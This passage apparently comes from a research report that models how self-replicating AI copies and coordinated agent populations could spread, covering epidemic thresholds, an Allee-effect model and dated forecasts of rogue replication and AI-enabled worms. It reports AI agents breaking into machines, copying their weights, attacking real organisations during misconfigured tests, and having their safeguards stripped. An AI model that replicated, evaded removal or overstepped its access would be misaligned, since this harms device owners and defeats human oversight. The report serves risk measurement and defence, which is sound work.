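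Whether the botnet would grow depends on how long copies last. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* reports Anthropic's statement that the network could keep growing if compromised devices infected enough further machines, which is the epidemic threshold in words. Suppose a Gemma copy lasts a week on average and that its unfinished work is lost with it. Then the formula for rented copies that each save alone applies, with D as the set-up time instead of the payback time: R = 1/(e^(δD) − 1). If set-up takes 71 hours, R is 1.9 and the botnet grows. If it takes 150 hours, R is 0.7 and the botnet dies out. Both set-up times are within Anthropic's range.

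### How long would a copy last?

The week in that calculation is an assumption, because no experiment has measured how soon people would find and remove AI copies outside a laboratory. Air and colleagues compare their 30 to 60 minutes per replication with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. If copies on hacked servers lasted ten days and always had a target available, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three would give an R of about 90. If the copies instead needed a week to find each target, R would be about 0.5.

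Ten days may be far too long or too short. Mandiant's figure describes intrusions by people who were usually trying to stay hidden, while an AI replicator has to move a very large file and keep GPUs busy. Air and colleagues note that large transfers and busy GPUs are normal in companies that work with AI, so they may not stand out there. Removal can also come long after detection. The number of Conficker infections halved about every 18 months, even though victims' internet providers could know of them.

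For household devices, Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify customers who have an infected device and limit their access until they fix it. According to Engadget, this was very effective against Mirai. But Asghari and colleagues found that national centres which helped providers warn customers had no visible effect on Conficker. This may be because limiting access made the difference, or because restarting a device removes Mirai but not Conficker. Either way, a δ taken from one botnet could be badly wrong for another.

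Researchers could measure part of δ without releasing anything that spreads. With management's consent, they could run a harmless program that keeps a company's GPUs busy and time how long the staff take to notice and stop it. An exercise with professional defenders in a closed network would show how removal changes once the defenders know what to look for. The table lists the terms of the growth equation by how well the experiments up to October 2026 support them.

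| Term | Best available evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Installation on an accessible machine | Up to 70% of ten trials; eight of nine hardware types | Measured in laboratories |
| Break-in and installation together (p) | 6% to 33% for models copying themselves; 81% for Claude installing Qwen | Measured on machines with planted weaknesses |
| Time per attempt on large GPUs (A) | 30 to 60 minutes | Measured |
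| Time per attempt on television boxes (A) | 28 to 150 hours | Estimated from token counts and speed |
| Change in p between generations | Fell from 19% to 6% in one study; rose from 45% to as much as 84% with notes in another | Measured, but under different conditions |
| Growth in a closed network | One host to about 20 in seven days | Measured, without defenders |
| Number of suitable hosts (N) | Few exposed servers with large GPUs; millions of weak household devices | Guessed |
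| Time to find a target on the internet (F) | None | Missing |
| Removal rate in the wild (δ) | None for AI copies; detection times and old botnets as rough comparisons | Missing, and the main gap |

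## 2026: a model in which large groups of agents grow and small ones shrink

In the growth equation, every copy has the same success rate, p, regardless of how many others are running, and most of the experiments tested one agent at a time. But agents that share their discoveries might succeed more often as their number rises. Crawley and Tanaka published a model of this possibility in October 2026. It was prompted partly by the attack on Hugging Face that July, in which agents coordinated through a message board. In their model, the same agents facing the same defences die out if their population is small and multiply if it is larger.

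### The Allee effect

Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932, he and a colleague found that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. ConservationBytes' *Classics* (2008) traces the idea to Allee's 1931 book *Animal Aggregations*, though Allee did not coin the name. Ecologists now use "Allee effect" for any case in which individuals survive or reproduce better when more of their own species are nearby.

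*Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, a study of polar bears, distinguishes weak and strong Allee effects. Under a weak effect, growth per head rises with numbers but is positive even in the smallest populations, while under a strong one it is negative below a critical size. Lidicker (2010), in *The Allee Effect*, explains that such a threshold can arise because small groups lose the benefits of cooperation.

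Allee effects can make a pest easier to eradicate, because people only have to push the population below its critical size. The same would be true of AI replicators. In the earlier model of rented copies, a raid that shut down half the population only delayed its growth, but with a strong Allee effect, a raid that took the population below the critical size could cause it to die out.

### What counts as a member

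Crawley and Tanaka call each member of the population a unit. A unit, like a copy, is a running AI system that can help add more units. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as one system.

Units include more than copies, because a population can also add units by recruiting AI agents that someone else is already running, or by using stolen access keys to run more agents on a company's service. Closed models can therefore spread this way without anyone stealing their weights. Recruitment could also be much faster than full replication, which took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade tests, because it doesn't require transferring a large file.

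### Agents working alone

Suppose an attempt to add units takes a time τ on average. During each interval of that length, every one of the N units makes its own attempt, which succeeds with probability q and then adds κ units on average. Over the same interval, a share μ of the existing units disappears, for instance because their computing budget runs out or defenders shut them down. The expected additions are κqN and the expected losses are μN, so

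τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The population grows if the success rate q is greater than μ/κ, where μ is the fraction of units that disappear per interval and κ is the number of units each success adds. If a tenth of all units disappear per interval and each success adds two, the success rate must be above 5% for the population to grow.

This is the epidemic threshold in different symbols. The infection rate β is κq/τ and the removal rate δ is μ/τ, so R0 = β/δ = κq/μ, which equals 1 when q = μ/κ. Mathematicians call a model in which individuals appear and disappear at given rates a birth–death process. Additions and losses are both proportional to N, so a thousand units grow or shrink at the same percentage rate as ten, and there is no critical size.

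### One joint attempt

In the collaborative version, all N units work on a single attempt during each interval. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN units, so

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

The reproduction number is now κp(N)/μ, which rises with the population size N if p(N) does. The critical size is the N at which p(N) reaches μ/κ.

Crawley and Tanaka estimate how p(N) rises by treating an attempt as a search through a tree. Adding a unit takes a series of steps, such as finding an opportunity, getting access, obtaining computing power and checking that the new system works. Each step has several options, and only some of them lead further. If each extra level of the tree multiplies the number of possible paths by B, searching to depth d takes work roughly proportional to B^d.

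If the units divide this work without repeating one another, a group of N can search

ln(N/N_ref) / ln B

levels deeper than a reference group of N_ref. With B = 2, doubling the group gains one level. With B = 10, it gains only 0.3 of a level.

Crawley and Tanaka also assume that each extra level solves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise still fail. The chance of failure then falls exponentially with depth, at a rate ρ per level. Since depth rises only with the logarithm of group size, the chance of failure falls as a power of group size:

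p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−g), with g = ρ/ln B.

Here p_ref is the reference group's success rate and g is the collaboration gain. (The paper calls the gain β, but this report uses β for the infection rate.) Each doubling of the group's size multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−g).

Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that this formula does not follow from the existence of a search tree. The second assumption is a convenient choice because it keeps p(N) between 0 and 1 for groups larger than the reference group and gives diminishing returns.

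### A critical size of 463 or 86

Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/g).

In the paper's main example, a group of 16 succeeds in 10% of its attempts, μ/κ is 0.20 and g is 0.035. Each doubling then lowers the chance of failure by only 2.4%. Lowering it from 90% to 80% takes nearly five doublings, and

N_crit = 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) = 463.

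If g is 0.07 instead, half as many doublings are needed and the critical size falls to 86. The table gives the reproduction number, κp(N)/μ, for both values of g.

| Units | g = 0.035 | g = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| 463 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 2.13 |

A test with 16 agents gives the same result in both cases, which would suggest that the population dies out. With 100 agents, the population shrinks in one case and grows in the other.

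The critical size is also very sensitive to losses. With g = 0.035, it rises from 82 to about 2,900 when μ/κ rises from 0.15 to 0.25, and nobody knows μ for AI copies with anything near that precision.

Growth just above the threshold is slow. If a tenth of the units disappear per interval and g is 0.035, a population of 1,000 at first grows by about 1% per interval and needs about 47 intervals to double. Doubling therefore takes about two days if an attempt takes an hour, and nearly a year if it takes a week.

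### What has to hold for a threshold to exist

The assumption that a success adds κN units is reasonable if the group finds a flaw in widely used software, or an access key that every unit can use at once, but not if each break-in yields only one machine. If each success added the same number of units regardless of group size, additions per unit would fall as the group grew beyond 16, and so would the reproduction number.

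A much smaller departure from proportionality is enough to remove the threshold. In the example with g = 0.035, no group of any size would grow if doubling a group's size increased the number of units it gained from each success by less than about 92%.

The model also holds the share of units lost constant, so large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. Crawley and Tanaka mention that μ could rise with N but don't calculate the effect. Suppose μ/κ is still 0.20 for 16 units, and each doubling of the population raises every unit's risk of loss by 3.5%. The critical size then rises from 463 to about 5,900. If each doubling raises the risk by more than about 4.3%, groups of every size lose more units than they add.

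A large group might plausibly be that much more visible, because its members exchange more messages and defenders have more chances to find one. Finding one member may also lead defenders to the rest, especially if they all use the same message board. But members of a larger group may also be better at warning one another and moving to new machines. If each doubling in size lowered the risk by about 3.4%, the critical size would fall to about 200.

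*Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* distinguishes an Allee effect in one component of growth, such as survival, from one in the growth of the whole population. The first does not always produce the second. Evidence that larger groups of agents succeed more often at hacking would be evidence of a component effect, but a critical size also requires an effect on overall growth.

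Crawley and Tanaka also assume that computing power, access keys and recruitable systems do not run out over the range of sizes they consider. If these become scarce only well above the critical size, the shortage limits the final population but barely changes the critical size. But if there are only a few hundred suitable machines, a population with a critical size of 463 can never reach it.

The average can also be misleading, because the joint attempt succeeds or fails for all agents at once. Suppose μ is 0.1 and κ is 0.5. A success then multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. At the calculated threshold, one attempt in five succeeds and the average factor is exactly 1. But one success and four failures multiply the population by 1.4 × 0.9^4, or about 0.92, so a typical population shrinks by about 8% every five intervals. The average stays constant only because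 a few lucky populations become very large.

*Pushed beyond the brink*, a study of extinction in changing environments, recommends defining Allee effects in such cases by the geometric mean, which describes the typical population. By that definition, the critical size in the example is about 1,900 rather than 463. The difference would be smaller if each success added fewer units or if the population made several separate attempts per interval.

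### When more agents get in each other's way

The search argument assumes that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. Crawley and Tanaka also examine three less favourable cases, with the other values as in their main example:

- Useful work grows as N^0.72 because agents duplicate or coordinate some of it. The critical size rises to 1,714.
- Useful work levels off, with a scale of 1,500 agents, because of a bottleneck such as a shared communication channel. The critical size is then about 550, but if g is below 0.026, no population grows.
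- Useful work peaks at 1,500 agents and then declines. Populations between about 760 and 2,610 grow, and both smaller and larger ones shrink.

Some experiments fit these cases. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), increasing a group of agents running OpenAI's o3-mini from 10 to 20 raised the number of completed tasks by 82%. The same increase slightly more than doubled the number completed by o3 agents, though they completed far fewer in total than the o3-mini agents.

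In another study from Tanaka's group, each agent saw part of a national flag, and the agents had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best, according to *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article on the Croatian technology site Mreža. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps. The comparison with hacking is loose, since agents looking for a way into a computer don't need to agree, and one that finds a way in can tell the others.

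*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents on six kinds of task. At best, a team scored 81% higher than a single agent, on financial analysis that was easy to divide. At worst, a team scored 70% lower, on planning in which each step depended on earlier ones. Replication involves both kinds of work, because agents can search for vulnerable machines separately but must break into a machine before installing anything on it.

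Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing power as the single agent. This makes their test stricter than the model requires, because a growing population gains computing power with every new unit. The relevant comparison is between a small group and a larger one with more computing power.

### Measured gains from larger groups

The most relevant data that Crawley and Tanaka cite are OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents on two tests. SEC-Bench Pro requires a working exploit for a known software flaw, and BrowseComp consists of difficult web searches. They fitted g separately for each of five reasoning-length settings.

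They also cite *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested much larger groups. Agents running on the same model had six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. On the five hardest programs in a standard test set, the average share of software tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. For one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, it rose from 33.9% with one agent to 55.1% with 1,024. The table gives the g that these results imply if the share of tests passed is treated as a success rate, and the critical size each g would give in the paper's example.

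| Test | Number of agents | g | Critical size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | 1 to 16 | 0.025 to 0.069 | 1,780 to 88 |
| BrowseComp | 1 to 16 | 0.113 to 0.328 | 45 to 23 |
| Five rebuilt programs | 1 to 128 | 0.026 | about 1,500 |
| Pandoc | 1 to 1,024 | 0.056 | about 130 |

Even within SEC-Bench Pro, the critical size varies by a factor of 20. Each fit uses only three data points, and OpenAI did not publish the number of trials or the margins of error. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check and warn against extending them to larger groups.

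In the results for rebuilt programs, g also does not appear to be constant. For the five programs together, it is 0.008 between 1 and 8 agents, 0.055 between 8 and 32, and 0.023 between 32 and 128. For pandoc, it is 0.061 up to 128 agents and 0.042 between 128 and 1,024. Some of this variation may be chance. Zhan and colleagues also started the agents one after another, which may explain part of the slowdown. The last of the 1,024 began more than an hour and a half into the six hours.

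Agents can pass more tests without succeeding more often. A rebuilt program that passes 55% of its tests is useful evidence of progress, but a replicator that stops partway through has produced no new unit. The agents also had a reliable shared workspace, a messaging service and a searchable record of one another's findings. A population spread over hacked machines would have to run something similar without attracting attention.

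Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding parallel agents to AI research mostly brings speed, and that their gains on harder problems often diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. If the same is true of hacking, p(N) could level off below μ/κ, and no group would be large enough to grow. But speed also matters for replication, because a shorter τ means more attempts before defenders act.

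None of these experiments measured how often a group succeeds in adding units. Crawley and Tanaka say that their model does not show whether current populations of agents are near a threshold.

### Testing larger populations

Crawley and Tanaka propose that AI developers test larger and larger groups of agents in controlled environments before deploying groups of that size. At each size, the developers would measure how often the group succeeds at hacking or at copying its weights out. They would also estimate how many further units the captured resources could support (κ) and how quickly defenders would shut units down (μ). From these figures they would calculate the critical size and keep their deployments below it. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16.

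The paper recommends that developers repeat the tests for every new generation of models. In the example, if a better model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15%, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90, even if the agents collaborated no better than before.

Measuring g precisely enough would take many runs. In the example, 64 agents would succeed in 14.3% of attempts if g is 0.035 and in 18.3% if it is 0.07. Even if the success rate for 16 agents were known exactly, it would take roughly 600 runs with 64 agents each to distinguish the two values reliably. A result that held up to 64 agents would still have to be extrapolated to 463, and a bottleneck might appear by that size.

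A closed test network without defenders also can't provide a realistic μ. Adding professional defenders to tests at several group sizes would show whether defenders find larger groups sooner, which would directly test the assumption that the loss share is constant. In the example, a rise in that share of a few per cent per doubling of group size is enough to determine whether a critical size exists.

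The proposal seems to have drawn no published reply or follow-up experiment so far. In related work a few months earlier, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derived three indicators of AI risk from ecological models (*The Ecology of AI Risk*). Until somebody measures success and losses at several group sizes, 463 only illustrates how a threshold could arise and has no value as a forecast.

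## 2025 and 2026: dated forecasts and how they can be scored

Crawley and Tanaka's example has no date, so nobody can check whether it came true. Some forecasts from 2025 and 2026 do have dates. Forecasters made them by writing a scenario, extending a trend in AI capability, or breaking a risk into parts and asking experts about each.

### A hundred thousand copies by November

*AI 2027* is a scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a more chaotic version, in which developers build the first AI that can copy itself across the cloud without human control in early 2026. About six months later, somebody openly releases a sufficiently capable model, and people deploy copies of it, some carelessly and some on purpose. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026, about a million in early 2027 and 1.7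 million by mid-2027.

The numbers are based on a supporting analysis, the "Rogue AI Count Forecast", which also estimates a saturation level at which bottlenecks make further growth difficult. In the story, 70% of the copies exist to earn money, and they spend most of it on more computing power. Another 20% work for states, which supply their initial resources. The rest have miscellaneous or destructive goals.

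If the forecast wave starts with one copy on 1 July, it must double 16.6 times to reach 100,000 by mid-November, or once every 8.3 days. The forecast population then takes five or six weeks to double, and later about four months, so its growth slows much like a logistic curve. But if people release 1,000 copies at the start, the population needs to double only every three weeks in the first phase. We therefore can't infer from the count how well the copies reproduce, because every human release adds to it. The surveys of PC viruses had the same weakness, since newly written viruses added to their totals.

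So far the public record looks nothing like the scenario. In October 2026, Anthropic said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. One copy in July, doubling every 8.3 days, would have grown to about 5,700 by then. A replicator released the day after the statement would have had to double every 2.9 days to reach 100,000 copies by the end of November, and no such outbreak seems to have become public by December.

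Hidden copies wouldn't make the forecast correct, because in the scenario the public panics briefly and governments hastily set up teams to hunt the copies down. Hiding 100,000 copies would also be hard, because at the illustrative price of $18,700 a year for a rented copy, they would cost almost $1.9 billion a year.

The closest real events to self-copying AI involve AI agents being tested. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes four cases in which misconfigured test environments gave Anthropic's models internet access and the models attacked real organisations. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Breaking into a machine is one step of replication, but none of the four cases involved a growing population of copies.

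Ånestrand's date for the first wave was therefore too early by at least several months. His forecast of a million copies in early 2027 is still arithmetically possible, but a single copy on 1 December would have to double every six days until the end of March to reach that number. Part of his scenario came true, since open-weight models could copy themselves between test machines by 2026. The scenario also requires copies that support themselves and survive attempts to remove them, and there is no good evidence of either.

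### How a small error grows

If a population doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t days, so a modest error in D produces a much larger error in the predicted count when t is many times D.

| Doubling time | Growth in 30 days | Growth in 60 days | Time from one copy to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 33,000-fold | 1.1 billion-fold | 33 days |
| 3 days | 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold | 50 days |
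| 4 days | 180-fold | 33,000-fold | 66 days |
| 8 days | 13-fold | 180-fold | 133 days |

If a forecaster puts the growth rate r too high by ε, the forecast count after time t is too high by a factor of e^(εt), which grows exponentially. With a doubling time of 2 days, a growth rate 10% too high makes the forecast 2.8 times the correct count after 30 days and 8 times after 60. An error in the starting number is less serious because the factor stays constant while growth is exponential. Starting with twice as many copies doubles the count on every later day.

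Nobody knows the growth rate of AI replicators to within 10%. Doubling times calculated from set-up times and success rates for television boxes range from roughly three to 12 days. At those rates, the number of copies would grow between 180-fold and a billion-fold in 90 days. The copies would run out of devices long before reaching the upper figure, and nobody could tell from early counts when that would happen.

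The scenario's count is just as sensitive to the doubling time. From one copy on 1 July, a doubling time of six days would give more than 7 million copies by mid-November, and one of 12 days would give about 2,700. The forecast's error is therefore better measured in doublings. If 2,700 copies existed, the count would be wrong by a factor of 40, but that is only about five doublings and would not be a fair reason to dismiss the whole account. A population of zero would suggest that the outbreak never started or that the copies could not sustain themselves, because no plausible error in the doubling time would explain it.

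### A trend line to the end of 2026

Anthropic's October 2026 forecast avoids this problem because it is about what small models can do. WAM's *Anthropic warns AI models could soon self-replicate* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year if they kept improving at their historical rate. GLM-5.2 is the large open-weight model that completed the replication test on imitation Android devices. Small replicators that carry their own weights might follow soon afterwards.

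*AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, contains a stronger version of the claim, that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. A small model could match GLM-5.2's general ability and still fail to spread from one television box to the next, so one version could come true without the other.

In the milder version, GLM-5.2's level is a stand-in for the ability to replicate. A widely used measure of a model's general level is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Clark describes as a score based on more than 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical method also common in school examinations. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. In a common version, the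 expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the logistic curve again, with capability in place of time. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because the method fits all the values together, it can compare models that have taken different tests.

To make a forecast from such an index, researchers fit a straight line to the scores of successive models and extend it to the target:

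time left = (C_target − C_now) / v,

where v is the number of points gained per year. Suppose the best small model is 4 points short and small models gain 16 points a year. They would reach the target in three months. If replication on real devices needs a model 4 points better than GLM-5.2, they would need six months. (These numbers are invented.) The date can therefore slip by months even if the trend holds perfectly.

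The trend may not hold either. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by Anthropic's version of the ECI. Progress that used to take 12 months would now take about six, with a range of four to eight. The finding covers Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased, and small open-weight models may be on a different trend.

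The slope also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks this interpretation no longer works when the latest internal models are included.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to this kind of extrapolation in general, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied.

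This objection applies to some parts of replication more than others. Getting a model to run on a new device is fairly similar to a benchmark task, because the copy either answers requests or it doesn't. Keeping the copy running there while the owner and the internet provider try to remove it is much messier. An index of general capability therefore probably predicts installation better than it predicts survival.

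The pace of AI progress is disputed, and it affects how to explain the absence of rogue copies in 2026. Zvi thinks AI research is accelerating several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. If so, slow progress is an unlikely explanation. Naam thinks *AI 2027* greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. If he is right, there may be no rogue copies because AI systems are still too unreliable outside tests.

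Anthropic attached caveats to its forecast. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the test results an "upper bound on real-world success", because the researchers had left the devices open. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech article, adds that Anthropic called its projection a rough estimate and had not shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices.

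Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what form replication would take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes three possibilities: a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a powerful model that quickly breaks into data centres, and a model that scams people for computing credits. Their growth rates could differ enormously, so even a correct date for the capability would not be enough to forecast the number of copies.

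### "The entire internet"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a bolder claim in September. The Korea Times reports that he suggested AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet" within a year or sooner, and that this raised eyebrows among cybersecurity specialists. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives his timeframe as six to 12 months and the possible damage as hundreds of billions of dollars.

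A botnet of two million devices, the size of Kimwolf, could reach two billion within a year if enough devices were vulnerable. It would need ten doublings, which would take one to four months at three to 12 days per doubling. It is harder to estimate what share of the world's devices one replicator could break into, and no experiment has measured that.

Some security experts had already raised practical objections to an earlier replication study. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, they pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, thought a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself for now because of the resources it would need.

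This argument is good for the largest models but weaker for small ones. A 9-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, which a home connection uploading 20 megabits a second can send in half an hour. Even so, TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic expects transfers of several gigabytes to be noticeable. A replicator would therefore have to choose between spreading quickly and staying hidden.

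Whether a botnet would persist depends on the removal rate, δ. *Anthropic предупреждает* cites a 92% clean-up of Mirai within 14 days as an example of what internet providers can do by isolating infected networks. If removal happened at a constant rate, δ was ln(1/0.08)/14, or 0.18 per day, and an infection lasted 5.5 days on average. A replicator that would double every four days without removal has a β of 0.17 per day, just below this δ, so it would slowly die out. One that would double every three days without removal would instead take about two weeks.

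The 92% figure can't apply to Mirai as a whole, which took about five weeks to halve after its peak, a net decline of only 0.02 per day. If removal were no faster than this, even a replicator that would double every 12 days without removal could keep growing. Amodei's warning is therefore much more plausible if most internet providers do nothing than if they quickly isolate infected customers.

### Worms that people release

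In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) ask how much harm would follow if AI helped people write worms that destroy or encrypt data. They work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Unlike self-copying AI, such a worm doesn't need to carry a model or pay for computers.

Their risk model has three parts: how many people or groups are capable of making such a worm, how willing they are to release it, and how much damage it would do. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose 1,000 moderately skilled hackers exist, one in 1,000 of them would release a worm in a given year if able to, and AI raises the share who are able from zero to 25%. The expected number of worms per year is then

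1,000 × 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.25.

If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. If the first attack causes $10 billion in damage, it adds an expected $2.2 billion a year. In Halstead and Righetti's own model, the increase is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide margins.

The growth rate does not appear in this calculation. Halstead and Righetti argue that the bottleneck is an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that gives a worm extensive control of a machine over the network without any action by the user. Their main evidence is that in April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months the WannaCry and NotPetya worms had used them. Once other people had the exploits, they could evidently do the rest of the work. Halstead and Righetti's survey respondents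 broadly agreed that making such an exploit is much harder than the other steps, in many cases by a factor of ten or more.

The history of worms supports leaving out the growth rate. Slammer infected most of its hosts in ten minutes, and a version half as fast would have done about the same damage. A forecast of yearly damage is therefore far less sensitive to the doubling time than a forecast of the number of AI copies on a particular day. Errors in the damage forecast come from the other terms and do not compound over time. If each of the three parts is uncertain by a factor of three either way and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about seven.

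Damage is one of the uncertain terms. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion, because WannaCry contained an accidental off switch and NotPetya's makers had designed it to confine its damage to Ukraine. Willingness to release worms is also hard to estimate. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks. Nobody knows how many individuals would release worms again if AI gave them the means.

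To supplement the model, Halstead and Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The survey ran in waves of 17 to 21 respondents, who considered two scenarios. In the baseline, AI stopped improving. In the other, respondents had to assume that a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time effort. They also had to assume that anyone could download the models, which had no safeguards.

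Under this assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The respondents had read an interim version of the report, so their agreement with it on the size of the risk is not fully independent. They disagreed considerably about how willing states are and how capable mid-level attackers are.

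The median expert expected AI to provide this much help by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that these dates "now appear conservative", because the survey ended in January 2026 and Claude Mythos was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. They did not think the condition had been met, since no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public. But they could not easily rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet it.

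An open-weight model has since come close to Claude Mythos Preview on some tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, produced working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests after Anthropic altered it to remove its safeguards.

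These results support a date earlier than 2029 but don't show that the condition has been met. An exploit that requires somebody to visit a malicious web page isn't an elite exploit, because it needs a user's action. The tests also measured what the model could do, not how much it helped moderately skilled hackers.

### Observations that would settle them

| Forecast | What to observe | By when |
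|---|---|---|
| Ånestrand's 100,000 copies, then a million | Running copies that obtain their own computers, counted from cloud accounts and seized servers | November 2026; early 2027 |
| Small models match GLM-5.2 (Anthropic) | The same replication test, directed by a model with at most 30 billion parameters | End of 2026 |
| Small replicators follow "soon after" (Anthropic) | A small model on one consumer device sets up a copy that sets up another | No date |
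| Amodei's persistent botnet | Hourly counts of devices that run or help run copies, before and after a coordinated clean-up | September 2027 |
| AI helps 25% of moderately skilled hackers make elite exploits (Halstead and Righetti's respondents) | A three-month trial with such hackers in a closed environment | 2029 or 2031 (medians) |

Several of these tests would have to be larger than the existing ones. GLM-5.2 took over all eight machines in four of five trials, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 28% to 99%. A small model that succeeded in two of five trials could be nearly as good or much worse. In a trial with 20 hackers, five successes would be exactly 25%, but the interval would be 9% to 49%. With 100 hackers and the same success rate, it would narrow to about 17% to 35%.

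A forecast also needs a probability. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the forecast about small models hasn't come true by Anthropic's date, a probability of 80% scores 0.64 and a probability of 20% scores 0.04. The reported forecast uses the word "could", which is compatible with either probability. Amodei's "might" has the same problem, and his claim is also about an ability, which an AI could have without anyone using it.

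The forecast of a $10 billion worm in 2026 has a probability, but it is conditional on a study that never took place, so the damage in 2026 can't show whether the respondents were right about the study's consequences. Even if the condition had held, one year would be weak evidence. Suppose the assumed help raises the yearly chance of such a worm from 5% to 15%. A year without one then has a probability of 95% without the help and 85% with it, and it would take about 21 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Researchers could get an answer sooner from smaller events. The next time somebody leaks a powerful exploit, they could record how many groups build a worm with it and how long each group takes, as they can for the two months in 2017.

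## Which parts of the epidemic model carry over to AI

Forecasts of AI botnets often use data from old malware in place of numbers that nobody has measured for AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Anthropic's researchers used the Kimwolf botnet to estimate how far an AI worm could spread. They called the estimate rough because it was based on one type of gadget and one past botnet. Data from old malware is more useful for some terms of the epidemic model than for others.

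Very early in an outbreak, the model carries over almost unchanged. While copies are few compared with the machines they could use, their number grows at the rate β − δ, whether each new copy runs on a hacked server or a rented one. Self-copying AI differs from worms in what determines the two rates and what eventually ends the growth.

### The pool of hosts

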